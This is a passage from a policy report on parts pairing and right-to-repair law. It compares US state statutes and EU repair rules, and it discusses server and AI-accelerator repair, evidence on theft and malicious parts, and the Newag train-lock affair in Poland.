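|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Yes, for three uses | Household electronics | Ban covers models new after January 1, 2025. Penalties from July 1, 2027 | Attorney General, after a consumer complaint |
| Colorado | Yes, except for repair records and standalone biometric parts | Most digital hardware, including business equipment | In force January 1, 2026. Ban covers models new after that date | Violations are deceptive trade practices. A private company filed the first suits |
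| Washington | Yes, except for standalone biometric parts | Household electronics | In force January 1, 2026. Ban covers models new after that date | Attorney General only |
| Texas | No, and manufacturers may require remote authorization | Electronics sold to consumers with a wholesale price of at least $50 | In force September 1, 2026. Manufacturers have a year from a product's first sale to supply parts | Attorney General only, after 30 days' notice |
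| Connecticut | No | Household electronics and major appliances | Products new from July 1, 2026 | Attorney General only |
| Kansas | No, and manufacturers may require authorization | Electronics sold to consumers with a wholesale price of at least $50, except home appliances | Products new from July 1, 2027 | Attorney General only, after 30 days' notice |

These laws are too recent to have changed much. Even the three bans apply only to new models, so they don't cover most phones now in use. In Texas and Kansas, a manufacturer that receives a notice from the Attorney General can avoid a lawsuit by fixing the problem within 30 days and promising not to repeat it.

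### Servers and other data-center equipment

Oregon's act applies to products that people generally use for personal, family or household purposes, regardless of how a particular buyer uses them. A graphics card sold for gaming would therefore remain covered if a company installed it in a server, but an AI chip that its maker sells only to data centers would not be covered. Washington and Connecticut have similar tests. Texas and Kansas cover only products sold to consumers and exempt information technology intended for critical infrastructure.

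Colorado has no such limit. Its act covers any hardware product from July 2021 or later that depends on digital electronics to work, and an owner can be a company. Its many exemptions include industrial machinery, power distribution equipment, energy storage and fire alarms, but not servers, storage systems or processors. Ubergizmo (2024) compared the act with Minnesota's, which also covers data-center and business equipment but excludes critical infrastructure. Colorado has since exempted quantum computers and quantum sensors, according to Compliance & Risks' *State by State Comparison Right to Repair Legislation Across the US* (2026), but it has no specific exemption for AI hardware.

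Suppose a technician in Denver moves a working AI accelerator card (a circuit board with one or more AI chips) from a broken server to another of the same model, and the second server won't start because the card's identifier is tied to the first. If the model is new enough, this would violate Colorado's first prohibition, just as blocking a replacement phone screen would. Recording the card's new location would not, since recordkeeping isn't one of the three banned uses. It is less clear how the law would apply to a card that stopped working because its location couldn't be verified. The check would depend on the card's location and not just its identity, but the chip would still need a unique identity to pass.

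The technician would also have fewer rights to tools than a farmer. Colorado requires manufacturers to supply what an owner needs to reset a security lock that a repair has disabled on agricultural equipment, but the 2024 act says this duty doesn't cover digital electronic equipment. If replacing a board tripped a security lock on a server, the manufacturer could withhold the reset tool. The pairing ban might still forbid the lock, but the technician would need a court ruling to that effect before the server ran again.

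Colorado's act doesn't require manufacturers to supply anything in violation of federal law, and it doesn't authorize repairers to alter equipment so that it no longer complies with federal law. If Congress required location checks for AI chips, as the Chip Security Act might, federal law would override Colorado's ban wherever the two conflicted.

### The fight over critical infrastructure

In February 2026, Colorado legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-090, which would have removed much of this equipment from the law (Colorado General Assembly, *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair*, 2026). The bill exempted information technology intended for critical infrastructure. It defined critical infrastructure, in terms borrowed from federal law, as systems so vital to the United States that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health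 or safety.

As amended in the Senate, the bill let the state's Attorney General review whether a product qualified, considering whether the manufacturer really intended it for critical infrastructure and whether it was sold under contracts with businesses or governments rather than in ordinary shops. Servers for AI data centers would easily have met the second condition. The first would have depended on whether a data center counts as critical infrastructure, and at least one of the bill's backers thought it did.

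The bill passed its Senate committee 5 to 0 and the full Senate 22 to 13. It then went to a House committee, which heard nearly two hours of testimony on April 27. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-090* (2026) lists seven witnesses in support, all from industry. They represented the networking equipment maker Cisco, the Repair Done Right Coalition and five trade associations. Fifteen people opposed the bill, including representatives of iFixit, recyclers, environmental groups and the National Federation of Independent Business. Four others, including a representative of Xerox, wanted amendments.

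The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group for electronics companies, argued in a letter to the committee that Colorado was letting anyone obtain parts, tools and documentation for data centers and internet infrastructure, including people who wanted to attack them. It warned that malicious firmware in a communications system could then disrupt emergency services or the power grid. The association also pointed out that the legislature had already exempted emergency communications and some energy equipment, and that none of the eight other states with electronics repair laws covered critical infrastructure.

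That last claim holds for the five states compared above, although their laws work differently. Texas and Kansas name critical infrastructure in an exemption, while the household tests in Oregon, Washington and Connecticut exclude most of it without mentioning security. So the laws don't show that all five legislatures shared the association's fear. The letter gave no example of an attack that began with repair tools or manuals, but a first attack of that kind could do great damage, so the lack of an example doesn't settle whether the fear is justified.

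Opponents replied that the security risk was small and the definition too broad. Erin Rosa, a security consultant who said she had found serious flaws in core networking hardware, wrote that repair tools were not the threat the bill's supporters described and that restricting them relied on secrecy instead of sound security. Chad MacDonald, who runs a one-person IT company and works for several county jails, wrote that jails and emergency call centers often use the same routers, switches and backup batteries as ordinary offices. A repairer couldn't easily tell which of them the law covered, and a jail might wait days for an authorized technician to replace a failed power supply. The Attorney General's review would have partly addressed these concerns, since products commonly sold in shops would probably have stayed under the repair law.

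Todd Bone, a consultant who is also treasurer of The Repair Association, described 35 years of repairing equipment in government data centers. Many still relied on older models that manufacturers considered obsolete and would no longer service. Bone has a financial interest in independent repair, as the trade groups have in restricting it. Even so, his account points to a security risk that the association's letter left out. An operator that can't get an old machine repaired may have to run it with a fault or replace it in a hurry.

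The committee voted 7 to 4 against sending the bill to the full House, then postponed it indefinitely by the same margin, which killed it for the session. Colorado's law therefore still covers data-center equipment. Hardly anyone raised the narrower question of whether repairers should receive tools that reset security functions. Those tools probably pose the greatest risk, and the 2024 act already lets manufacturers withhold them. An exemption limited to such tools would have been easier to defend than one for whole classes of machines.

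### The first lawsuits

In the summer of 2026, Acme Revival, a Colorado company that connects customers with repair technicians, filed what it believes are the first lawsuits under the state's electronics repair law. It sued Toast, which makes payment terminals for restaurants, Owl Labs, which makes meeting cameras, and Blackmagic Design, which makes digital film equipment. Waste Dive reported that Acme accuses each manufacturer of failing or refusing to provide the materials Acme needed for repairs. Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) quoted Acme as saying that it had received hundreds of repair requests for Toast devices, for faults including dead batteries, broken touchscreens and failed card readers.

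These disputes are about supply, so they may not clarify what the pairing ban means, but they could show how far the law reaches. A restaurant's payment terminal is business equipment, and a household test like Oregon's would probably exclude it. If the court accepts that Toast owes Acme parts, companies that repair servers will have a useful precedent. The suits will also test whether a private company can enforce the law. Washington, Texas, Connecticut and Kansas don't allow private enforcement of their repair laws. The reports from early September 2026 describe newly filed complaints, with no ruling in any of the three cases.

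Acme is an awkward company to lead such a test. In June 2025, Colorado's attorney general accused it of bait-and-switch practices and asked a federal bankruptcy court to deny debt relief to the company and its owner (*Attorney General Phil Weiser sues to protect consumers*, 2025). According to Denver7, Acme had been suing dozens of its customers over storage and diagnostic fees, and a judge threw out 47 of those suits. None of this affects whether Toast had to supply the parts, but the defendants may well use it to question Acme's account of the repairs it couldn't complete. A weak first case could also discourage other repairers from suing.

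### Federal limits on breaking a software lock

State repair laws specify what manufacturers must supply and, in three states, what their software may not do. They can't permit an owner to break a software lock, because federal copyright law governs that. Section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998, forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The software in a phone or server is usually copyrighted, so a person who bypasses a lock to complete an otherwise lawful repair may still break federal law.

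Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular activities on the advice of the U.S. Copyright Office. One current exemption lets people bypass locks to repair devices designed mainly for consumers. But the Librarian can't lift the same section's separate ban on making or selling tools for bypassing locks. So a phone repairer may be allowed to bypass a lock but have no lawful way to buy the software to do it. Someone repairing a data-center server can't rely on the consumer exemption.

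The next round of exemptions is under way. In November, the Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026), an update for repair shops, reported that the Copyright Office planned to recommend renewing the consumer exemption and that comments on proposed new exemptions were due by December 7, 2026.

The pairing bans partly avoid the problem because a compliant device has no lock on working parts to break. Section 1201 therefore matters most for older models, devices in states without a ban, and servers outside Colorado.

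## What European Union law requires

The European Union has no general ban on parts pairing. Its repair directive forbids manufacturers of certain products from impeding repairs without a good reason. Its rules for phones and tablets allow pairing but require manufacturers to give professional repairers the software to complete it. A clause in its battery law is the closest to Oregon's ban, but it applies only to batteries.

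### Who owes a repair to whom

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on common rules promoting the repair of goods* (2024), usually called the Repair Directive, has applied since July 31, 2026. An older EU law already made sellers responsible for defects that existed when the buyer received the product, for at least two years. The new directive covers other defects, such as later damage and wear. If a consumer asks, the manufacturer must repair the product within a reasonable time, for free or at a reasonable price. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, this duty falls on its authorized representative in the EU or, if it has none, on the importer or distributor.

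A manufacturer can refuse a repair because it is impossible, but not because it would be uneconomic or because somebody else has already worked on the product. A manufacturer that sells spare parts and tools must charge prices that don't deter repair.

These duties apply only to products whose repairability another EU law already regulates, and only to the extent of that law's repair requirements. The laws, listed in an annex, cover washing machines, dishwashers, refrigerators, vacuum cleaners, tumble dryers, electronic displays, welding equipment, phones and tablets, servers, and goods with the kind of battery used in e-bikes. The European Commission's web page *Directive on repair of goods* notes that domestic space heaters were added to the list in July 2026. Laptops and game consoles aren't on the list.

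### The bar on impeding repairs

Article 5(6) of the directive covers parts pairing, although it doesn't use the term. Manufacturers of listed products may not use contract terms, or hardware or software techniques, that impede repair "unless justified by legitimate and objective factors". In particular, they may not impede independent repairers' use of original, second-hand, compatible or 3D-printed parts that comply with the law on matters such as product safety and intellectual property. The sentence about parts names only independent repairers, so owners who do their own repairs can rely only on the general ban.

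The directive's wording gives a fair idea of what a manufacturer would have to show to keep a pairing check. However, the directive doesn't define "legitimate and objective factors", and courts have had only four months to interpret the phrase.

It could first argue that the check doesn't impede repair at all. That argument should succeed for a settings menu that lists a part as used, and probably for a calibration step that any repairer can finish in a few minutes. It would fail for a check that leaves a working part switched off.

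The manufacturer would then need a legitimate reason. Article 5(6) names only the protection of intellectual property, which the directive's preamble explains as preventing the unauthorized use of protected works. Microsoft's anti-piracy reason for pairing the Xbox One's disc drive would fit well if the directive covered consoles. The article introduces intellectual property with the word "including", so other reasons can count too, and security, safety and theft prevention are the obvious candidates.

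The reason must also be objective, which presumably means someone other than the manufacturer can verify it. A manufacturer that blocks unknown fingerprint sensors would need to describe a realistic attack, and a general preference for its own parts wouldn't be enough. Finally, the reason must justify the particular restriction. EU courts usually ask whether a milder measure would have achieved the same aim, and many pairing checks would be hard to defend on that point.

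Apple's checks show how the results might differ:

- **Third-party face sensors.** Apple's case is strongest here because of the security risk.
- **Donor face sensors.** Its case is weaker if the sensor is an original one, since Apple's own software can link such a sensor to an iPhone 16 or 17. Apple would need a technical reason for refusing on another model.
- **The iPhone 18 Pro's camera.** Picture quality is a legitimate concern, but a notice and default settings would address it without keeping the camera off.
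- **Locked donor parts.** Deterring theft is a legitimate aim. The lock is easy to justify if the owner has reported the phone stolen, and much harder if the owner sold the phone and forgot to turn the lock off.

Phone manufacturers could also argue that they only have to follow the EU's rules on phones and tablets. Those rules are among the laws in the annex, whose "specific requirements" Article 5(6) leaves intact, and they include provisions for manufacturers that pair parts. The phone rules are probably better read as a minimum, since they require a manufacturer that pairs parts to provide software but don't give it a right to pair them. Until a court decides, the directive's effect on phones will be uncertain.

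The directive has no direct equivalent of Oregon's rule on misleading alerts. According to its preamble, however, falsely claiming that an independent repair creates a safety risk could be an unfair commercial practice under existing EU law.

### How the directive becomes national law

A directive binds governments, which have to write it into their own law before it can bind companies. According to the European Commission, member states had to do this and apply the new rules by July 31, 2026, but its page doesn't list which of them met the deadline. In a country that hasn't yet done so, a repairer generally can't sue a manufacturer on the basis of the directive alone.

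National governments have little freedom over the content of the rules. Article 3 forbids national rules that diverge from the directive, so a country probably couldn't remove the exception for legitimate factors and copy Oregon's ban for the listed products. Governments have more freedom over enforcement, because they set the penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and decide whether public bodies, consumer or environmental groups, or professional organizations may bring cases. An association of repair shops might therefore be able to challenge a pairing check in one country but have to persuade a regulator to act in another. The directive also makes collective lawsuits on behalf of consumers possible, whereas in Oregon only the Attorney General can enforce the repair law.

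### Serialized parts in phones and tablets

Regulation 2023/1670 has applied to phones and tablets since June 2025. It contains ecodesign rules, which set design and repair standards for a type of product. Unlike a directive, a regulation binds companies without any national law. According to a European Commission summary, manufacturers must keep critical spare parts available for seven years after they stop selling a model in the EU, and deliver them within five to ten working days.

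The rules call a paired component a "serialized part", which draft annexes from the Council of the European Union define as a part with a unique code paired to one particular device. Software must pair any replacement before the new part and the device will work fully. Oregon's legislators set out to stop this kind of restriction. The EU rules don't forbid it, but they require the manufacturer to give professional repairers non-discriminatory access to any software or firmware they need for the replacement. iFixit's *Ecodesign for Smartphones Now in Effect* called this approach "wishy-washy" and complained that it hinders people who repair their own phones.

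The rules may also cover donor parts. The draft annexes specify that spare parts may be second-hand, and the regulation's preamble (European Commission, 2023) likewise refers to spare parts "regardless of whether they are new or used". A shop that fits a screen from a broken phone can therefore argue that the manufacturer must give it the pairing software, an argument it could not make in Texas.

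### A duty of access compared with a ban

Suppose a repair shop fits a working donor screen, and the phone turns off a feature until someone runs the manufacturer's pairing software. In Oregon, if the model is new enough, the manufacturer has probably already broken the law, because pairing has reduced what the phone can do. Under the EU's phone rules, the manufacturer breaks the law only if it denies the shop the software.

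The difference may not matter much while the manufacturer supports the phone and its tools work well, but it matters more for old phones. If the duty to provide pairing software ends along with the duty to supply parts, the phone will still check its parts after repairers have lost the right to the software they need to pass the check. A ban avoids this problem because the phone has to accept a working part even if the manufacturer no longer runs a server for it. A ban also protects owners, whereas the access duty, as the Commission summarizes it, is for professional repairers.

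A duty of access lets the manufacturer keep a check that protects a fingerprint sensor, and gives the repairer calibration data that a ban alone wouldn't provide. Breaches are also easier to prove. A regulator can establish fairly quickly whether a shop received working software, while a case under a ban may depend on whether an uncalibrated camera counts as a working part.

Lawmakers can both ban the harmful uses of pairing and require manufacturers to supply their pairing software, as Oregon did. The EU may have done something similar by adding Article 5(6) to the phone rules, depending on how courts read the article and those rules together.

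### The battery clause and a possible wider ban

The EU's Batteries Regulation, a 2023 law covering batteries from production to disposal, treats software more strictly. Article 11(8), due to apply from February 2027, forbids using software to impede the replacement of a portable or e-bike battery, or of its key components, with a compatible one, and has no exception for legitimate factors. But a manufacturer might comply and still make the device worse after the replacement. For example, Apple used to hide the health reading of third-party batteries, but this didn't stop anybody from installing one.

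The same article requires many products to have batteries that people can remove. EUbusiness' *New exemptions added to EU rules on removability of batteries* (2026) reported in July that the Commission was exempting six more product categories from this requirement. The requirement concerns physical access to the battery, so the ban on obstructive software may still apply to the exempted products.

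The battery clause could become the model for a much broader rule. The Commission plans to adopt repairability requirements, covering many types of product, in the first half of 2027. *Preparatory study for the setting of horizontal ecodesign requirements on repairability* (Spiliotopoulos, Naumann and Faraca, 2026), a draft from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists 30 possible requirements, including a pairing ban taken from the Batteries Regulation. The ban is in the group that could apply across products with little or no adjustment.

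The draft would let a device notify its user about a non-original part as long as the notice doesn't affect how the device works, worsen the user's experience or impede the replacement. Right to Repair Europe's *Feedback Preparatory Study for the Setting of Horizontal Ecodesign Requirements on Repairability* (2026), from a coalition of more than 190 organizations, asks the Commission to ban recurring notices. It argues that they make owners think a repaired device is inferior even when the new part performs identically, and that inspectors would struggle to verify whether a notice worsens the "user experience". Both points seem right. Buyers of used phones benefit from knowing which parts are original, but a permanent entry in the settings menu gives them that information without repeated alerts.

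### How far the rules reach servers

Article 1 of the Repair Directive limits it to goods purchased by consumers, meaning people who buy for purposes outside their trade or profession, so it doesn't cover servers bought by a company that runs a data center. Without that limit, Article 5(6) would forbid a manufacturer to make a server reject a working second-hand accelerator card, because the directive's annex includes the EU's ecodesign rules for servers. The European Commission's *Servers and Data Storage Products* describes these servers as business-to-business computers.

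The listing could still help a hobbyist who buys a retired server for home use. Article 1 doesn't require the manufacturer to have sold the product to a consumer, so the hobbyist could argue that the ban on impeding repairs applies. A manufacturer might find it easier to remove a check from a whole model than from only the few machines in private homes, but a data-center operator could hardly rely on that when planning repairs.

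The server rules do cover business equipment. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/424* (2019) exempts high-performance servers, including those designed for deep learning, from its idle power and energy efficiency requirements but not from its repair provisions. It excludes servers with more than four processor sockets, but only central processors count, so a machine with two of those and eight AI accelerators is still covered. Some rack-sized AI systems may fall outside the rules, because the regulation also excludes certain high-reliability servers that arrive as complete, pre-tested racks with at least 32 input/output slots.

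For the servers it covers, the regulation requires that:

- fastenings and seals don't prevent anyone from taking out parts such as the processor, memory, motherboard and graphics or expansion cards for repair or reuse
- independent maintenance companies, brokers and other repair businesses can get disassembly instructions free of charge after registering
- security updates remain available free for at least eight years after the manufacturer puts the last unit of a model on the market, with the latest firmware available for the same period either free or at a fair price.

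None of this limits pairing. If the technician in Denver who moved an accelerator card between two servers did the same job in Dublin, EU law would ensure that the card could be removed from the first machine, but the second could still reject it. The regulation defines disassembly as taking something apart so that it can be put back together "and made operational", but the duty covers only "joining, fastening or sealing techniques", which don't include software locks.

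The Commission has been working on a replacement. *Exploring the Future of Circular Economy Eco-design Requirements* (Compliance & Risks, 2025) describes a draft that the Commission circulated before a meeting in March 2025. The draft would require manufacturers to supply certain spare parts for at least five years after they stop selling a product. It would also end the exclusion of large servers, and so cover more rack-sized AI systems. Compliance & Risks calls the draft's treatment of serialized parts a ban on pairing, but the provisions it lists amount to a duty to provide access, like the one for phones. Manufacturers would have ten working days to give professional repairers the software that makes a replacement part fully functional.

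Under the draft, a manufacturer could require notification and authorization before someone replaces a serialized part, and its website would have to explain how to provide both remotely. The wording suggests that the server's owner gives the authorization. If so, the manufacturer would learn about each replacement but couldn't block it, and could keep an accurate record of which part is in which machine.

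The planned general requirements probably won't fill the gap in the meantime. According to Right to Repair Europe, the draft study leaves servers out on the grounds that independent repairers and end users play little part in repairing them. The coalition objects that this treats the present lack of independent repair as a reason not to make it possible. The premise is also doubtful for servers, because the 2019 regulation gives third-party maintenance companies and spare-parts repairers a right to information, which would make little sense if hardly any existed.

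The Commission can still finish new rules for servers under its old ecodesign law, according to slides from the Joint Research Centre (2025). That option expires at the end of 2026, and the Commission's page on servers still lists the 2019 regulation as under review. If it misses the deadline, the Commission will presumably have to start again under the newer ecodesign law, which could delay the access duty for servers by years.

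## Evidence on what binding protects and what it costs

Manufacturers defend pairing mainly as protection against theft, malicious components and unsafe parts. The evidence for this defense is fairly good for locking whole stolen phones but much weaker for blocking individual parts.

### Theft

Apple introduced Activation Lock for whole phones in September 2013. Most Samsung phones had no equivalent for several more months, which created something close to a natural experiment. In June 2014, New York's attorney general published a comparison of thefts in the six months before and after the change. In San Francisco, robberies of iPhones fell by 38 percent while robberies of Samsung phones rose by 12 percent. In London, thefts of Apple devices fell by 24 percent while those of Samsung phones rose by 3 percent.

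A general fall in street crime can't easily explain these figures, since it should have affected both brands. But the lock may have shifted some thefts to Samsung phones instead of preventing them. Samsung's phones were also becoming more common, and the two six-month periods fell in different seasons. The lock probably reduced iPhone theft, but by less than it seems from the raw numbers.

The lock did not end phone theft. London's police recorded about 80,000 stolen phones in 2024. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that many phones stolen in Western cities end up in Shenzhen, where traders buy locked ones for their parts. This trade is the best argument for extending the lock to parts, as Apple did in 2024. The effect of that step is harder to measure, partly because Google strengthened Android's theft protection at about the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group. The effect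 may also be small for screens, since locked screens remain usable.

### Malicious replacement parts

In *Shattered Trust* (2017), Shwartz, Cohen and colleagues tested what a hostile replacement screen could do. They took apart the screen of a Huawei Nexus 6P, an Android phone, and wired a cheap microcontroller between the phone and its touch controller, the chip that senses fingers. The rest of the phone was original and ran the standard software.

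The microcontroller could read every touch and add about 60 false ones per second. Using only these two abilities, it installed an app in 21 seconds, emailed a photo of the owner in 14, and sent the owner's unlock pattern to a shared online whiteboard in 16. It also replaced a web address that the owner had typed with a fake one in under a second. These four attacks needed no software flaw, because the phone accepted input from its screen without verifying it. A fifth attack also exploited a flaw that Google rated critical, in the software that communicates with the touch controller, and took full control of the phone in 65 seconds.

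The experiment shows that such an attack is possible, but not that anyone has carried it out on real customers. The microcontroller sat on a board outside the phone, although the team argued plausibly that a factory could fit a similar chip inside a screen. On a second device, an LG tablet, they only managed to crash the software. They also estimated that 400 million phones had replacement screens, by assuming that 20 percent of all phones had had their screens replaced. But the 21 percent figure in the survey they cited is the share of owners using a phone with a cracked screen, not the share using one with a replaced screen.

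Pairing by serial number would not have stopped any of the five attacks. In the first four, the touch controller was genuine and the hostile chip only read, altered or added messages, so the serial number would have passed through unchanged. In the fifth, the chip switched the controller off and imitated it, and could have copied its serial number too. Even a cryptographic check of the part would fail unless it also protected every later message. Shwartz and colleagues recommend a small filter on the phone's main board that monitors what the screen sends. They expect it to be quicker to introduce than encryption or authentication, since neither the processor nor the screen would have to change. Such a filter could accept screens from any manufacturer, but it might have trouble detecting false touches that look like a real person's, because those messages are correctly formed.

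### Batteries and counterfeits

In November 2011, an iPhone 4 began smoking on an Australian passenger plane. Investigators found that an unauthorized repairer had misplaced a small screw, which punctured the battery. Independent repairs can be dangerous, as this one was, but a check of serial numbers would not have found the screw. Original batteries can fail too. Samsung withdrew the Galaxy Note 7 in 2016 after faulty batteries from two of its own suppliers caught fire.

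Cases like these can't show whether third-party batteries fail more often than originals. That comparison would require counts of fires and of batteries in use for each group, and a burned battery is often hard to trace.

The evidence on counterfeits has a similar gap. Shwartz and colleagues cite a 2016 investigation by the safety company Underwriters Laboratories, which found that nearly all of the 400 iPhone chargers it obtained in eight countries were substandard counterfeits. They also cite a lawsuit in which Apple said that almost 90 percent of the "genuine" products it had bought from certain Amazon sellers were fake. Counterfeits are common in some markets, but most of these products plug into a phone from outside, so the figures don't measure the failure rate of the screens and batteries that repair shops fit.

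*Nixing the Fix* (2021), a report to Congress by the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, is the broadest official review of manufacturers' reasons for restricting repairs. The commission asked for comments and research in March 2019, held a workshop that July and approved the report unanimously in May 2021. It found "scant evidence to support manufacturers' justifications for repair restrictions" and no empirical support for the claim that faulty third-party repairs would damage manufacturers' reputations or make them liable.

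These findings rest mainly on what companies and others chose to submit, as TechNation, a trade magazine for people who maintain medical equipment, pointed out. The FTC didn't measure accident rates itself. Manufacturers had a strong incentive to submit any good evidence they had, so its absence weakens their case, especially on common repairs such as battery replacement. It weakens their case less on rare attacks, which might leave no record. The report also covers repair restrictions in general, and appeared before most of the current pairing rules.

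### Repair prices, used devices and waste

Pairing's effect on repair prices is hard to separate from the effects of other manufacturer controls on repair. The Face ID lamp for iPad Rehab's water-damaged iPhone, for example, was expensive both because of pairing and because Apple sold it only with a screen. U.S. PIRG, which campaigns for repair laws, estimated in 2021 that the average American household could save about $330 a year by repairing more and replacing less. But that figure covers appliances and electronics of all kinds and assumes that people would keep them much longer, so the savings from ending pairing alone would be far smaller.

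People who don't repair their own devices lose money too. A broken phone is worth roughly what its working parts would sell for, so a refurbisher who can't fully reuse them will pay less for the phone. Some owners then replace a device they could have repaired. Claire Wack, an FTC attorney, argued in 2023 slides published by the Oregon Legislative Assembly that repair restrictions push consumers to do this, and that the burden may fall more heavily on lower-income communities and communities of color. She was giving her own views, and the slides didn't estimate how many products people had replaced early.

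Most of the environmental harm from replacing a phone comes from making the new one. Apple estimates that production causes around four-fifths of an iPhone's lifetime carbon emissions. Phones make up only a small part of the 62 million tonnes of electronic waste that the United Nations counted worldwide in 2022, so easier phone repair would do more to reduce manufacturing emissions than to reduce the total weight of waste.

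These estimates assume that manufacturers keep their prices the same. The economists Chen Jin, Luyi Yang and Cungen Zhu dropped that assumption in a 2023 model, *Right to Repair*, and got less comfortable results. In their model, cheaper independent repair affects the price of a new product in two opposing ways:

- It makes old products better competitors for new ones, so the manufacturer may cut its price to persuade people to replace instead of repair.
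- It makes a new product more valuable to the buyer, so the manufacturer may raise its price. For example, if one phone in four breaks and the cost of repair falls from $200 to $100, the average buyer saves $25, and the manufacturer can try to charge up to $25 more.

In the model, as repair gets steadily cheaper, the manufacturer may first cut the product's price and later raise it. The price cut can increase production and waste, and the later increase can leave consumers worse off than before. Under some conditions, the manufacturer, consumers and the environment all lose.

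This is a serious objection to the idea that repair laws must help consumers, but it shows only what could happen. The results depend on what a product costs to make and how easy it already is to repair, and a manufacturer with strong competitors would find it harder to raise its price. The model also deals with the cost of repair in general, which a ban on pairing is likely to change much less than a law that also guarantees parts and tools, so I expect a smaller effect on prices.

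### The Newag trains

The most detailed evidence of the harm binding can do comes from Poland, where a train manufacturer allegedly used location and component checks against independent repairers. In 2021, the regional operator Lower Silesian Railways invited bids to overhaul eleven Impuls trains, due for major maintenance after a million kilometers. Newag, which had built them, lost to an independent company, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS). According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), SPS bid about $5.5 million, some $750,000 less than Newag.

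In spring 2022, SPS reassembled the first train following a manual of about 20,000 pages. The on-board computer showed that the train was ready, but the motors got no power. A second train failed in the same way. Soon the operator's six longest trains were out of service and it had to cut its timetable, while SPS faced penalties of more than $1,000 a day for each train. Newag blamed a "safety system" that the manual didn't mention.

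SPS then hired three analysts from Dragon Sector, a Polish hacking group: Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz. They copied the computers' memory byte by byte through a debugging interface and compared trains that ran with trains that didn't. By changing a few stored settings, they got a train moving 48 minutes before a delegation arrived from the operator, which had been about to cancel SPS's contract.

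Over the following months, they reported finding several kinds of lock, which varied from train to train:

- **Location.** The software contained the coordinates of several workshops, including one belonging to PESA, a rival manufacturer in Bydgoszcz. A train that spent at least ten days in one of these areas would no longer run. Newag's own workshop was also listed, but with an extra condition, presumably for testing.
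- **Time without moving.** Some trains locked after standing still for 21 days, according to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor*.
- **Component identity.** One lock stopped the train if somebody replaced a particular component, which the software recognized by its serial number.
- **Distance.** Another train had an instruction to break down after a million kilometers.
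- **Date.** One train reported a false compressor fault from November 21, 2022. Its software tested whether the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. The programmer had probably meant "any time after November 21, 2021", when the train was due for maintenance. Because the software tested each number separately, the fault disappeared on December 1 and returned on December 21.

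The analysts also found that pressing the right sequence of buttons in the cab would release a lock. After the media reported that SPS had got a train running, a software update removed this option. One train had a device with a mobile-phone modem that received information about whether the train was locked. The team examined 29 trains used by several operators and found undocumented functions in 24 of them. The sample included many trains that had already broken down, so the share of all Impuls trains with such functions could be lower.

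In *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) ("Is the Polish railway safe?"), Newag denies all of this and says it has never installed anything meant to cause breakdowns or keep competitors from servicing its trains. It argues that it had no motive, since maintenance is only about 5 percent of its business and breakdowns hurt its reputation. It says SPS took on work without the software license it needed and then had hackers break into a safety system. It also accuses SPS of fitting unsuitable wheels and brake discs to other trains.

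The motive argument has some force, but 5 percent of a large manufacturer's business is still worth protecting, and the Lower Silesian contract alone was worth millions of dollars. The complaints about wheels and brakes, if true, are a good reason to inspect SPS's work, but they don't explain how workshop coordinates got into the software.

Newag has also suggested that competitors or the hackers tampered with the software. This is hard to believe of the hackers, because SPS hired them only after the trains had stopped. Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, also quotes a passage from Newag's own lawsuit in which the company accepts that Dragon Sector installed no modified software. He reports that CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, considered the analysts' conclusions credible. I think the evidence that the locks existed is strong. Who ordered them, and who inside or outside Newag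 knew about them, remains unproven.

The lawsuit began in Warsaw in August 2024. Newag demanded almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million) from SPS and the analysts, mainly for copyright infringement. It asked for a closed trial, but the judge refused. Krechetov and Savenkova reported in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and for the cost of the idle trains.

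Much of the case depends on what counts as a repair. The EU's highest court has ruled that a lawful purchaser of software may decompile it (translate it back into a form people can read) to correct errors. Newag argues that the analysts changed only a stored setting, so they corrected no error and had no need to decompile the software. Woźniak replies that they couldn't have known which setting to change without studying the software. The analysts deliberately left the software unmodified, since a modified version would have needed new certification before the train could legally carry passengers, and for that reason they didn't fix the train with the date lock. Newag also maintains that neither SPS nor the operator ever had a license, and that the ruling therefore wouldn't protect them.

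Prosecutors in Kraków are investigating whether somebody misled the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss, according to Prokuratura Krajowa (2024), the national prosecutor's office. In February 2025, Myrcha (2025), a deputy justice minister, told parliament that one of the investigation's main aims was to find whoever had introduced the locks. The evidence at that stage didn't support a charge of endangering the public. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau has separately audited a 2016 contract for 17 trains, according to its *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*.

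Newag's accounts for 2025 list only court disputes about land (Newag, 2026). They report no outcome for the software cases, which may still be open. The affair hasn't driven buyers away. Newag's pre-tax profit nearly tripled in 2025, to 432 million złoty, and in January 2026 the Małopolska region ordered seven more trains with most levels of maintenance included. A buyer who signs such a contract is less likely to end up in SPS's position, but also gives up the chance of a cheaper maintenance bid later.

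The reported locks relied on a component's serial number and the machine's location, which are also the two things a chip-tracking system would check. The conditions weren't in the manual, so the operator had no way to learn about them or challenge them.

### Which benefits require blocking a part

Deterring **theft** probably does require blocking parts. If a stolen part still works normally, a thief can sell it to a buyer who doesn't care that a menu describes it as stolen. But the block only has to cover parts from devices reported lost or stolen. Blocking every part with an unfamiliar number also blocks the much larger supply of legitimate donor parts.

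**Replacing a fingerprint or face sensor** justifies blocking only the login that the sensor controls. In early 2016, some iPhones stopped working altogether and showed an "error 53" message after a repairer had replaced the fingerprint sensor. Apple then issued an update that made the phones usable again but kept fingerprint login off, so an unknown sensor still couldn't unlock them.

To guard against other malicious parts, the phone needs to check what they do. A filter like the one Shwartz and colleagues propose would block harmful messages from any screen, including an altered original.

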